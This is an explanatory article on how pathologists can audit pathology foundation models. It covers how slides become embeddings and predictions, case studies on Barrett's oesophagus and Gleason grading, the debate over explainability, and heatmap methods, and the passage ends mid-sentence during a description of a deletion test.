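# How pathologists can audit pathology foundation models

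## How a pathology foundation model turns a slide into a prediction

Pathologists diagnose disease by looking at tissue. A laboratory preserves a sample, usually in formalin, cuts it into very thin slices, mounts them on glass and stains them. The most common stain is haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. The pathologist then examines the morphology, the visible form and arrangement of cells and tissue, which the profession describes with a standard vocabulary.

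A pathology foundation model is a large neural network trained on millions of small images of tissue with no diagnoses attached. It is an encoder, which means it turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Separate, smaller task models use these embeddings to predict whether a patient has cancer, which mutation a tumour carries or how long the patient is likely to survive. The numbers are not labelled, so a pathologist cannot tell what a prediction is based on by reading them. An audit is a planned, documented examination of whether stated claims about the model hold, and someone other than the developer can check that examination. Following a single sample through the system, such as a biopsy from the lower oesophagus of a patient under surveillance for cancer, makes it clearer what there is to audit.

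### From glass slide to patches

A scanner photographs the entire slide and stores the picture, called a whole-slide image, at several resolutions. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology* (Song, Jaume and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual range as about 0.25 micrometres per pixel (40× magnification) to about 2 micrometres per pixel (5×). The full image often exceeds a billion pixels and can be 100,000 times as large as the 256 by 256 pixel pictures common in computer vision, which is too large for a network to process in one pass. Software therefore separates the tissue from the empty glass and divides the tissue image into a grid of small squares called patches.

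At 20× magnification, one pixel covers about half a micrometre, so a patch of 256 by 256 pixels covers about 128 micrometres on each side, enough for roughly a hundred small, tightly packed cells. Microsoft's *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*, a model release from August 2026, assumes about 10,000 patches per slide in its cost estimates, or roughly 1.6 square centimetres of tissue at this patch size, though a small biopsy yields fewer patches.

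Magnification determines which features a patch shows. A patch at 20× or 40× shows the texture of nuclei but may cut a gland in half, while a patch at 5× shows the tissue architecture but not the nuclear detail. Song and colleagues note that models can distinguish subtypes of lung carcinoma at 5×, but that predicting a mutation usually requires 20× or more.

### From patch to embedding

The encoders UNI, UNI2-h and Virchow2 recur in the audit literature. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced UNI, which was trained on about 100 million patches from 100,426 slides, most of them from two Boston hospitals. UNI returns 1,024 numbers per patch. Its successor, UNI2-h, returns 1,536 numbers per patch and has 681 million adjustable parameters, according to the developers' *Model Card for UNI*. *Virchow2* (Zimmermann, Vorontsov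 and colleagues, 2024) describes the encoder of the same name, which was trained on 3.1 million slides, has 632 million parameters and returns 1,280 numbers per patch.

All three are vision transformers, which divide the patch further into squares 14 or 16 pixels wide, convert each square into a list of numbers, and mix the lists over many layers so that each reflects its square's surroundings. An additional list, the class token, collects information about the whole patch rather than a particular square, and its final state commonly serves as the embedding. Zimmermann and colleagues join the class token to the average of all the other lists, which doubles Virchow2's output to 2,560 numbers. But PRISM2, a slide-level model from Paige, the company behind Virchow2, takes only the 1,280-number version as input. Two groups that both report on "Virchow2 embeddings" may therefore have analyzed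 different embeddings.

Either way, the encoder discards a great deal of information, and its training determines what it keeps. A colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 values, which the encoder reduces to 1,024 numbers, a compression of roughly 200 to 1.

### Training without labels

Developers train the encoder with self-supervised learning, in which the training task is built from the images themselves, without pathologists marking mitoses or tumour borders. Nobody could mark 100 million patches, and the developers want embeddings that will also work for tasks they have not yet thought of. The most widely used method is DINOv2, which comes from general computer vision.

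Chen and colleagues describe how UNI was trained. The training program takes one patch and makes two altered copies, for example by cropping it differently and shifting the colours. It gives one copy to a "student" network and the other to a "teacher" network, then adjusts the student until the two outputs agree. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's earlier parameters, so it has no outside knowledge. The program also hides some squares of the image from the student and scores how well the student reproduces the teacher's output for those squares, using only the visible tissue around them.

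If training rewarded only agreement, a network could succeed by giving every patch the same embedding. The recipe therefore also pushes the embeddings of different patches apart. This is awkward for tissue because, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, two patches of ordinary connective tissue can be nearly identical, and the standard DINOv2 penalty grows without limit as two embeddings approach each other. For Virchow2, they replaced it with a bounded penalty.

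Human judgement enters through the choice of distortions, because the encoder learns to ignore whatever the program alters between the two copies. Standard cropping also stretches the image, which changes the shapes of cells. Because cell shape carries diagnostic meaning, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced standard cropping with a version that needs much less resizing. They also discuss colour changes that imitate differences between staining laboratories. Training rewards the encoder for capturing any feature that the distortions leave intact and that helps to tell patches apart. This includes the outline of a malignant nucleus and may equally include traces of a particular scanner.

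### Why the individual numbers have no names

There are two reasons not to expect a single number in a UNI embedding, such as the 312th, to measure something like lymphocyte density.

The later steps don't depend on the axes of the embedding space. A simple task model computes a weighted sum of the embedding's 1,024 numbers, so if someone rotated all the embeddings and rotated the weights to match, every prediction would stay the same. Distances between patches would not change either. A pattern can therefore lie along any direction in the space, and few directions correspond to a single number in the embedding.

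The other is crowding. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that networks represent more properties than they have units, so they store the properties in overlapping form. For example, two numbers can hold three patterns if each pattern pushes the pair in a different direction, 120 degrees apart. The first number then rises for one pattern and falls by half as much for each of the other two, so its value alone cannot separate those two. This works well enough as long as the patterns seldom occur together. A unit that responds to several unrelated patterns in this way is called polysemantic.

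Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, call single embedding dimensions "very polysemantic", but they cite earlier work for this and give no count. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives one for AlphaEarth, an encoder for satellite images of the Earth's surface. It compared each embedding dimension with 20 groups of concepts, and the median dimension aligned with 12 of them. Re-drawing the axes along the directions of greatest variation only reduced this to 9, so changing the axes did not solve the problem. These figures may not hold for tissue, but embeddings generally mix several concepts in one dimension, which is why auditors use sparse autoencoders to rewrite an embedding using a much larger set of directions.

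The raw numbers are still informative. In the same satellite study, the dimensions that best matched a given group separated it from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also responded to a median of eight groups each.

### From thousands of embeddings to one prediction

The biopsy is now represented as a table with thousands of rows, one per patch, but the hospital's records hold only one diagnosis for the whole slide. Multiple instance learning means learning from data like this, where a label applies to a whole set and nobody knows which members justify it.

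Averaging all rows would be the simplest way to get from the table to one list of numbers, but a small focus of cancer would vanish in the average. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average whose weights the task model learns from the data. If $\mathbf{h}_k$ is the embedding of patch $k$ and the slide has $K$ patches, the slide's embedding is

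$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \mathbf{h}_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\tanh(\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}_j)\}}$$

Training adjusts the matrix $\mathbf{V}$ and the vector $\mathbf{w}$, which together give each patch a score. The exponentials turn these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A final layer converts $\mathbf{z}$ into probabilities for the possible diagnoses.

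Suppose 50 of 10,000 patches contain tumour, and each scores 6 points higher than the other 9,950. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the tumour patches together receive 67 per cent of the weight. In a plain average, they would receive 0.5 per cent.

The order of the patches doesn't change the formula's result, so this kind of task model can't use a patch's location in the tissue. A weight gives only a patch's share of the average. Whether the patch pushed the prediction towards cancer or away from it also depends on the final layer.

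Developers usually keep the encoder frozen and train only the task model, partly because the encoder and all the patches of a slide do not fit together in a graphics processor's memory. Judging by its layer sizes, the pooling model that Chen and colleagues attached to UNI as a task model has about one million parameters, while a typical encoder has hundreds of millions.

### What the models do in 2026, and how well

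Most of this work is still research. UNI2-h is licensed only for non-commercial academic use, and Microsoft states that its August 2026 models have not been validated for diagnosis or treatment decisions. Researchers mainly use the encoders to detect, grade and subtype cancers, predict molecular markers from ordinary H&E slides, and estimate prognosis. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* compared 19 encoders on such tasks, using 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients with lung, colorectal, gastric or breast cancer. CONCH, an encoder trained on images together with text, performed best overall, with Virchow2 a close second.

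Barrett's oesophagus provides an example closer to everyday practice. In this condition, the lining of the lower gullet changes to an intestinal type, and in a minority of patients it progresses through dysplasia, a precancerous abnormality, to adenocarcinoma. In *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett’s esophagus pathology*, Kazemi, Saueressig and colleagues (2026) tested 19 pathology encoders on 3,528 slides from 790 patients in a German multicentre cohort. They kept the encoders frozen, trained an attention-based task model on each, and repeated this over ten random splits of the data. They then averaged the predictions of the five models that agreed best with the expert diagnosis.

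The combined model detected cancer well, with an AUROC of 0.909. It correctly classified 97.6 per cent of the slides without cancer and 73.1 per cent of those with it. Its overall accuracy was 95.9 per cent, but a program that always answered "no cancer" would score about 93.5 per cent, because only 6.5 per cent of the slides showed cancer.

The combined model recognised only 52 per cent of dysplastic slides when sorting slides into normal tissue, Barrett's without dysplasia, Barrett's with dysplasia and cancer. Maier (2026), in *Nineteen Foundation Models and Barrett's Esophagus*, reads the published results as showing that it classified about a quarter of the dysplastic slides as non-dysplastic and a fifth as cancer. A patient whose dysplasia is missed could wait too long for the next endoscopy. The 52 per cent figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of almost 18 points between splits,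 which is unsurprising because the cohort had 145 dysplastic slides and each test set had about 15. Maier adds that the researchers picked the five models using the same splits on which they then tested the combination, which tends to inflate its measured performance.

### Where the fault can lie

A model can miss dysplasia for several reasons, which need different remedies. The encoder may give dysplastic glands and merely inflamed ones almost the same embedding, in which case no task model can tell them apart. Or the embeddings may differ clearly enough, but the task model, trained on about 116 dysplastic slides in each split, weights the wrong patches or draws its decision boundary in the wrong place. More examples might fix that without any change to the encoder. The error may also come from the laboratory process around both models, such as a poor stain, a blurred scan, software that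 mistakes pale tissue for empty glass, or a wrong diagnosis in the records.

The Barrett's results narrow this down only a little. Every encoder fed the same design of task model, so differences in performance reflect the encoder. ResNet50, a network trained on everyday photographs, reached an AUROC of 0.811 on the four-way task, while the pathology encoders all scored between 0.882 and 0.901. CONCH found 63 per cent of the dysplastic slides, more than the combined model did, so the encoder also has some effect on how many dysplastic slides are missed. But Kazemi and colleagues found that the encoders' predictions matched one another more closely than they matched the experts' diagnosis. This suggests that the errors share a cause, which could be the scarcity of dysplastic slides, a gap common to encoders trained in similar ways, or the reference diagnoses themselves, since experts disagree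 most about dysplasia.

Tissue preparation and scanning remain the least examined possible causes of the missed dysplasias. All the biopsies were scanned on one type of scanner, and the cohort's tissue was preserved in PAXgene, a fixative that, as far as the researchers know, appears in no encoder's training data. They had no matching formalin slides for comparison, so it is unknown how many of the missed dysplasias were due to the fixative.

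## What an audit by pathologists has to establish

The Barrett's study did not determine which part of the system caused the missed dysplasias. An audit may settle this if someone states a specific claim about how the model works and then runs a test that the claim could fail. The difficulty depends on the claim, since it is much easier to show that an embedding holds some trace of a tissue pattern than that a model grades a cancer for reasons a pathologist would accept.

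### What makes a model auditable

Whether a model can be audited depends on the network itself, which parts of the system the auditor can reach, what the developer has documented, and whether a test exists for the claim in question. Researchers who can download an encoder's weights can examine it freely. If a company builds the same encoder into a closed product that returns only a grade, most of those examinations become impossible.

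*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies and defines seven terms that the field uses inconsistently. Auditability is not among them, but several describe part of it. Transparency is whether the developer discloses enough about the architecture, training data and known failures for others to scrutinise the system. Explainability concerns the evidence that accompanies an output, such as a heatmap. A vendor may supply a heatmap for every slide and still withhold the make-up of the training cohort, so that a hospital cannot check whether its own patients resemble that cohort. Interpretability means that a person can follow the reasoning directly from the model's structure or outputs. A pathologist may be unable to do this with a foundation model even when its weights and training data are published.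 Justifiability is whether a hospital can defend using the model, given the evidence on accuracy, fairness and the standard of care.

An explanation has causal validity if the feature or region it points to influences the model's prediction. An auditor can test this by changing that feature or region and seeing whether the prediction changes. Causal validity concerns the model, not the disease, so an explanation that points to a pen mark on the glass has causal validity if removing the mark changes the model's diagnosis. Causability is the extent to which an explanation helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding of why the model gave its output, and only experts can judge it. The pen mark explanation would have low causability even if it described the model accurately.

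Contestability is a property of the workflow around the model. It means that pathologists and patients can inspect, challenge, override or appeal an output. In an example from Innani and colleagues, a pathologist overrides a suggested cancer grade and records the disagreement in the report, which triggers a review. An audit needs a similar process at its start, so that the auditor can use recorded overrides to choose cases, and at its end, because findings protect patients only if someone can act on them.

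### How an audit differs from validation and from an explanation

Prostate cancer is a good example because pathologists grade it by a visible feature, the architecture of its glands. They assign Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, with higher numbers for more aggressive growth, and combine the patterns into a Grade Group from 1 to 5. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) presents a grading system built on the encoder UNI2-h and compares it with three pathologists on 339 biopsies. It measures agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On slides from a Leica scanner, κ was 0.75 to 0.80 between the system and the pathologists, and 0.75 to 0.84 among the pathologists themselves.

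That comparison is validation. It supports using the system on similar slides, but it does not show which tissue structures the grades depend on.

A heatmap with a bright area over a suspicious gland in one biopsy doesn't establish what the model relied on, because a separate method produces the heatmap and can be wrong about the model. Innani and colleagues note that different methods routinely highlight different regions of the same slide. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that attribute a slide-level prediction to named tissue concepts. On its benchmark, dense attribution, which spreads the credit over the whole bank of concepts, did no better than a random baseline, while sparse attribution, which credits only a few, recovered a substantial part of the known morphology.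 Both methods return a list of real pathological terms, so a pathologist reading the list for a single patient would probably have struggled to tell which to believe.

Pathologists auditing a model therefore decide on the claim and the test beforehand, examine many cases, and include controls that show what a meaningless result would look like.

### Four claims about one gland pattern

Cribriform glands, one of the growth forms within Gleason pattern 4, look like a sieve. The accepted definition, as *Current grading of prostate cancer* (2025) gives it, is a continuous sheet of malignant epithelial cells with several gland openings that are easy to see at low magnification, and with no connective tissue or mucin between the glands. Someone who says that a grading model "uses cribriform glands" may mean any of the following:

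1. The embedding contains the cribriform pattern.
2. Pathologists recognise the pattern in what the auditor has found.
3. The predicted grade depends on it.
4. That dependence is medically sound, and no shortcut drives the result. (A shortcut is a signal unrelated to disease that a model uses because it happened to go along with the label in training.)

Each claim needs its own evidence. *Beyond XAI* (2026) takes a similar approach to cancer biomarkers, using a matrix organised by claim. It is meant to complement standards such as TRIPOD+AI, which covers the reporting of prediction studies, and PROBAST+AI, which covers their risk of bias.

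To show that the embedding contains the pattern, an auditor has to find cribriform glands from the embedding alone, in tissue that was not used to set up the search. Zafeiriou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to express UNI2-h's output for each 32-micrometre-wide square of tissue as a combination of features from a dictionary of 2,048. They then adjusted the dictionary to match pathologists' outlines, which gave them 24 features for cribriform glands. The sum of these features' activations separated cribriform from other tissue with an AUROC of 0.899 on samples outlined by other groups of pathologists, and 0.849 on biopsies from a hospital that had contributed nothing to the system.

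The external figure may overstate how well the detector recognises cribriform glands, because these glands count as pattern 4 and a detector can score well by telling pattern 4 from everything else. When Zafeiriou and colleagues kept only patches of pattern 4, the AUROC fell to 0.789. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 0.63 to 0.96, because the test set had only 21 patients. The results also come from the 18th of the encoder's 24 blocks, so a hospital whose task model uses the final embedding would have to repeat the test on that embedding.

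The wording of the claim also matters. Large cribriform glands show the strongest link with aggressive disease, and *Analysis of separate training and validation radical prostatectomy cohorts* (2022) proposes a diameter of 0.25 millimetres as the threshold for "large". The grading system's patches are 0.128 millimetres wide, so a gland of that diameter spans about two patches in each direction. Because the encoder processes each patch separately, an embedding can encode cribriform architecture, but the gland's size can be determined only when a later step combines neighbouring patches.

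Pathologists have to judge whether each feature shows a pattern they recognise. Of the 24 features, 20 coincided more strongly with the cribriform outlines than with those of any other gland type. This is decent evidence, but the names came from fitting features to existing outlines. A stricter test is to show pathologists the tissue that activates a feature, without the proposed name, and ask what they see. *Histoscope* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for inspecting such features, reports a blinded study of this general kind on colorectal tissue. Two pathologists judged 82 per cent of the feature panels to show one recognisable pattern.

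How well pathologists agree with one another limits what any such test can show. *Cribriform versus Intraductal* (2024) reports that they generally agree on cribriform glands, but *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4* (van der Slot, Hollemans and colleagues, 2020) found little data on how well they agree in practice.

Neither claim so far concerns the prediction. An embedding can contain a recognisable pattern that the task model ignores. To show that the prediction depends on the pattern, which Innani and colleagues call causal validity, the auditor has to alter the pattern and check whether the prediction changes. They describe a failure in which an explanation highlights cribriform architecture, but the prediction stays the same when the auditor covers that architecture up, which shows that the model was using something else.

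Zafeiriou and colleagues changed the features instead of the image. When they set the 24 cribriform features to zero (an ablation), the system assigned pattern 4 to 32 per cent fewer squares of tissue. When they also removed the features for poorly formed and fused glands, the reduction was 49 per cent. On a subset of 100 slides, removing all these features reduced the count by 54 per cent, while removing the same number of unnamed features, chosen at random but matched for how often they were active, changed it by at most 12 per cent in either direction.

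The grade depends on cribriform features, but the model still makes half of its pattern 4 calls without any of the named evidence for that pattern. Some of these calls may depend on a gland type for which the researchers had too few examples to define features, and others on something no pathologist has looked at. Because a prediction can depend on evidence that nobody recognises, establishing one of the four claims does not guarantee the others.

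Medical soundness has a clinical part and a technical part, and cribriform glands seem to meet the clinical part. *Current grading of prostate cancer* links them to lymph node metastasis, recurrence after surgery and death, and participants at the 2019 consensus meeting of the International Society of Urological Pathology agreed that pathologists should always report them. A pathologist would therefore accept them as a reason for a higher grade, as causability requires.

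However, intraductal carcinoma, which grows inside existing ducts, can form the same sieve-like sheets as invasive carcinoma. The layer of basal cells around the gland is gone in invasive carcinoma but persists at least in part in intraductal growth, and pathologists often need an extra stain to see the difference. A feature that responds equally to both would not specifically detect invasive carcinoma, even if pathologists recognised the pattern and the feature influenced the model's output.

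The technical half of the audit is the search for shortcuts. Zafeiriou and colleagues ran their system on 323 biopsies, each scanned on three scanners. The system's grades on the Leica scans agreed with its grades on the Grundium scans at κ 0.87, but with its grades on the Hamamatsu scans at only 0.74. The tissue was identical, so something else must have affected the grades. This does not prove that the model learned a shortcut, which would require scanner to have been correlated with grade in the training data. An audit can only list the shortcuts the auditor tested for, with the result for each, so it cannot rule out all of them.

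### What each level of access allows

Hospitals and outside researchers rarely have access to the whole system. An auditor may have the full weights, or only stored embeddings and the matching image patches, or may only be able to submit images and see the outputs.

| Access | Embedding contains the pattern | Pathologists recognise it | Prediction depends on it | Dependence is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
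| Full weights of encoder and task model | Testable at any layer | Testable | Testable for image regions and internal features | Testable for each suspected shortcut |
| Stored embeddings and their patches | Testable for the stored layer | Testable | Testable only with the task model as well | Scanner traces detectable, but not whether the prediction uses them |
| Outputs for submitted images | Only by inference from changed outputs | Testable for image regions only | Testable for image regions only | Partly testable, by rescanning or editing slides |

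An auditor can learn a surprising amount from embeddings alone. The *Histoscope* study worked from UNI embeddings, and anyone who has embeddings can train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property such as scanner type from them. But embeddings don't show how a task model uses them. The task model is usually tiny compared with the encoder, and a vendor could in principle release it to an auditor.

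An auditor who can see only a model's outputs has to test it by altering the image. Innani and colleagues recommend methods that cover parts of the slide and record how the prediction changes, since these work even on vendors' closed products. These methods take a lot of computation, up to thousands of runs per slide for those that use random masks. If the cover is a black square, the prediction may change because the square is unlike any tissue in the training data, and not because a gland is hidden. Innani and colleagues advise blurring the region or filling it in from neighbouring tissue instead.

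An auditor who cannot submit images and sees only a table of past predictions cannot test any of the four claims directly. They can only measure accuracy, broken down by hospital, scanner or patient group.

### Keeping the evidence outside the encoder

Some researchers avoid the problem of unreadable embeddings by building the reasons for a diagnosis from measurements. *Toward Auditable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in Pathology* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that outlines and classifies the cell nuclei in a patch, then stores their size, shape, texture and position in a database. A language model writes queries to the database in SQL, a standard language for searching tables. Another step compares the results with reference ranges for each possible diagnosis and rates the fit from "excellent" to "poor".

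This approach appeals to pathologists because each query is recorded, anyone can rerun it, and a doubtful number can be traced to particular cells in the image. For a cribriform gland, a query might count the openings enclosed by one unbroken cluster of epithelial cells, which is close to the textbook definition. In one example from the study, a conventional image network misclassified a tubular adenocarcinoma as papillary. The measured proportions of tumour cells and gland openings fell in the range for the tubular type, which supported the correct diagnosis.

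The system does not diagnose very well from the measurements alone. Cao and colleagues tested it on two sets of tissue patches, one of colorectal tissue with six classes and a harder one with seven histological subtypes. They also tested the conventional image network, whose workings can't be traced in the same way, both alone and combined with the queries.

| System | Colorectal patches, accuracy | Seven-subtype patches, accuracy | Auditability as rated by Cao and colleagues |
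|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries and language model | 65.2% | 45.0% | Full |
| Image network alone | 94.2% | 78.0% | None |
| Both combined | 96.5% | 83.5% | Full |

The rating in the last row is hard to accept. Cao and colleagues define auditability as the availability of executable evidence traces based on measured features, and the combined system produces such a trace. But most of its accuracy comes from the image network. With a fifth of the patches held back for testing, adding the queries increases the number classified correctly by only about ten in each set. When the two parts agree, the report cites cell measurements for a diagnosis that the image network would have reached anyway, and those measurements may be unrelated to how the network reached it.

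The trail has its own weaknesses. A neural network outlines the nuclei and can make mistakes, so even a correct query can summarise the wrong cells. Some of the reference ranges come from the language model's general knowledge rather than from a source a pathologist could look up.

An evidence trail gives a pathologist something to check in an individual case, and disagreement between its measurements and the network is a useful warning. But learning what the network depends on still requires examining its internals or at least perturbing its inputs. That work would be unnecessary only if the measurements were accurate enough to use without the network.

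### The case against requiring any of this

Doctors prescribe many treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London argued from this that accuracy should matter more than explanation in medical AI, and *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) quotes his observation that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) makes a related point about evidence-based practice, that clinicians can appraise an opaque model much as they would a drug trial, by looking at how researchers tested it and whether the patient resembles the people in the data.

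The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) came to a similar position for AI tests that guide cancer treatment. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* (Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, published online in November 2025) reports the views of 37 experts over four rounds of anonymous voting. The panel considered it essential to have a sound reference standard, good performance, and evidence that the results hold across settings. They wrote that explainability "may not be mandatory".

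In the same sentence, the panel also recommended experiments to detect shortcuts, which later accounts tend to omit. One is to remove clinically relevant tissue and check that performance drops more than when the background is disturbed. Another is to add artificial stains, blur or text to see whether they change the model's predictions. These experiments test dependence and soundness, and most don't require access to the weights. The panel declined to require an explanation of every prediction, but it did not reject auditing.

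In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods offer "false hope" to anyone who wants to understand a decision about a single patient. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they reasoned that explanations can be useful for studying a model in aggregate, but that users often cannot tell whether an explanation for one patient is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

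Explanations may even do harm. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when a model displayed its formula than when it displayed nothing. The report also describes research on how clinicians use advice they believe comes from a machine. Experts rated such advice as less reliable than advice from a person, but it swayed their decisions as much as it swayed those of novices.

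### What outcome validation alone can miss

Cinà and colleagues concede much of this, particularly for images. A heatmap that highlights a kidney doesn't show whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Similarly, a heatmap over a cribriform gland could reflect the sieve-like architecture or just a darker stain. With named features, the auditor removes a feature whose meaning has been tested rather than an area of the picture. This reduces the ambiguity, but only to the extent that the names are right.

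They argue that any medical model needs thorough validation whether or not anyone can explain it, so validation and explanation are not alternatives. They also doubt the comparison between models and drugs. Radiography machines are a closer parallel, and hospitals allow only trained specialists to operate them because the machines can fail in ways that the operator has to control. Trials are also slow and expensive, their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, and their results go out of date. An examination that exposes an implausible model early could save the cost of a trial.

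Validation can miss a model's reliance on the scanner instead of the tissue. Suppose a hospital sends difficult prostate biopsies to scanner A and routine ones to scanner B, in equal numbers, so that 80 per cent of the slides from A contain pattern 4 and 20 per cent of those from B do. A model that predicts pattern 4 from the scanner alone is right 80 per cent of the time. It will be just as accurate on any validation set from hospitals that assign cases this way. Once both scanners receive the same mix of cases, with pattern 4 in half of them, its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. An audit could have found the fault beforehand by scanning the same slides on both machines.

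Better validation would also catch this fault. The ESMO panel requires results to stay consistent across scanners and laboratory protocols, and a comparison of this kind revealed the drop on the Hamamatsu scanner. The internal features added a clue to the cause. In tissue that the system called tumour, the named features made up 38 per cent of the total activation on Leica scans and 31 per cent on Hamamatsu scans. Because the recognisable evidence was weaker on Hamamatsu scans, the developers know to start with how the encoder responds to that scanner, not with the rules that turn patterns into a grade.

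Ghassemi's conclusion is compatible with this. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, she holds that explanations should be used to audit and monitor models, and that doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. The dispute is therefore mostly about who looks at the explanation. A clinician with one patient and a few minutes has no controls to compare the explanation with, whereas an audit team can measure how often the explanation method misleads across hundreds of slides.

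Pathologists have also begun to argue that attention to morphology could help with adoption. In *A Boveri perspective on cancer biomarker testing using artificial intelligence*, Conde, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) propose that standardised annotation of visible features would make AI biomarkers easier to explain and therefore easier to deploy responsibly. One of them sat on the ESMO panel. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs to be tested.

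Innani and colleagues take a middle position, that explainability is not always necessary but matters more as the stakes rise. The ESMO classes suggest where an audit is most useful. A pathologist can check a model that counts stained cells by recounting them on the same slide, but a risk score from a model trained directly on survival data can't be compared with anything on the slide, and a fault might show only years later in patients' outcomes. Such a model may also rely on patterns that have no name in pathology, so an auditor can establish that the score depends on a feature long before anyone can judge whether it should.

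## Seeing which tissue and which patterns a model responds to

To find out what a risk score depends on, an auditor will usually start with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks some parts of a slide as more important than others. Several quite different calculations produce such overlays. Other methods synthesise images of the patterns a model responds to most strongly, instead of analysing individual slides.

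### Attention maps

The heatmap that needs the least computation colours each patch by its attention weight $a_k$, the share its embedding gets when the task model averages the embeddings. The model already calculates these weights for every prediction, so the map adds almost no work.

The colours show each patch's attention weight relative to the others on the same slide. With 10,000 patches the average weight is 0.0001, so software rescales the weights on each slide to run from 0 to 1, as in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026). Every slide therefore has a patch in the hottest colour, even if the slide contains no tumour. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) shows the effect on a few lymph node slides, where attention maps had strong highlights even in tissue without cancer.

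The map also leaves out the effect of the task model's final layer. Suppose that layer is linear, with a vector $\mathbf{c}$ that turns the slide's embedding into a score for cancer:

$$s = \mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,(\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_k) + b$$

Each patch contributes its attention weight multiplied by $\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_k$, a value that is positive when the patch counts toward cancer and negative when it counts against it. A patch with weight 0.010 and a value of +0.2 adds 0.002 to the score, while a patch with weight 0.004 and a value of −3 subtracts 0.012. The second patch looks less than half as important on the map, but it moves the score six times as far, in the opposite direction. In task models with more complicated layers, attention weights track patches' contributions even less closely. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning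 for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that patches with low attention can contribute substantially to the prediction.

### Gradient-based maps

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input number changed slightly. The simplest gradient map colours each patch or pixel by the size of its gradient, but this can hide the strongest evidence. The output may rise steeply at the first signs of a pattern and then level off, so the gradient is close to zero where the pattern is most obvious.

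Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a neutral reference input $\mathbf{x}'$, moving in small steps to the real input $\mathbf{x}$, and adding up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(\mathbf{x}) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\mathbf{x}' + t(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The values for all inputs add up to the model's output for the real input minus its output for the reference. Positive values are evidence for the prediction, and negative values are evidence against it.

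The result depends on the reference. *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (2026) used an image filled with the average colour of the training set as its reference. The resulting map for a breast cancer patch fitted the expectation that dark, densely packed nuclei are a strong sign of cancer. Some of that pattern may come from the arithmetic, because the formula multiplies by the distance from the reference, and dark nuclei are further from the average colour than most tissue. An auditor can check this by repeating the calculation with a different reference, such as a blurred copy of the patch.

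Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output. Layer by layer, it divides the output among the units below according to what each contributed, until it reaches the input. Innani and colleagues warn that maps from this family of methods are sensitive to scanner, stain and hospital, so the map is worth remaking from a second scan of the same slide.

All these calculations can stop at the patches or continue through the encoder to the pixels. A patch-level map requires only the task model and the stored embeddings. A pixel-level map also requires the encoder's weights, but it can show details much smaller than a patch.

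Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a planted shortcut in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*. They put a 5-by-5-pixel square, close in colour to stained tissue, in the corner of every training and test patch that showed cancer. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the test set. LRP maps showed that it relied on the square, which covered less than a thousandth of each patch. One affected patch was enough to reveal this, whereas a map with one colour per patch would have shown nothing wrong.

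The planted square was easy to find because it was in one place, but a colour cast from a scanner covers every pixel, so no region stands out. Some legitimate evidence is also spread across the slide. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, point out that when a model calls a colon slide negative, a map of the supporting regions may highlight the entire slide.

### Testing a map by deleting the highlighted tissue

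If a map correctly ranks the tissue by importance, removing the top-ranked tissue should change the prediction quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked tissue should hardly change it. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, turned this into a test for slide-level models. They sort a slide's patches by their score on the map and divide them into 100 groups. Then they remove the groups one at a time, highest first, and run the task model again after each removal. They repeat the procedure with the lowest group first. If $f(X_m)$ is the output after $m$ groups are gone, the map's score is

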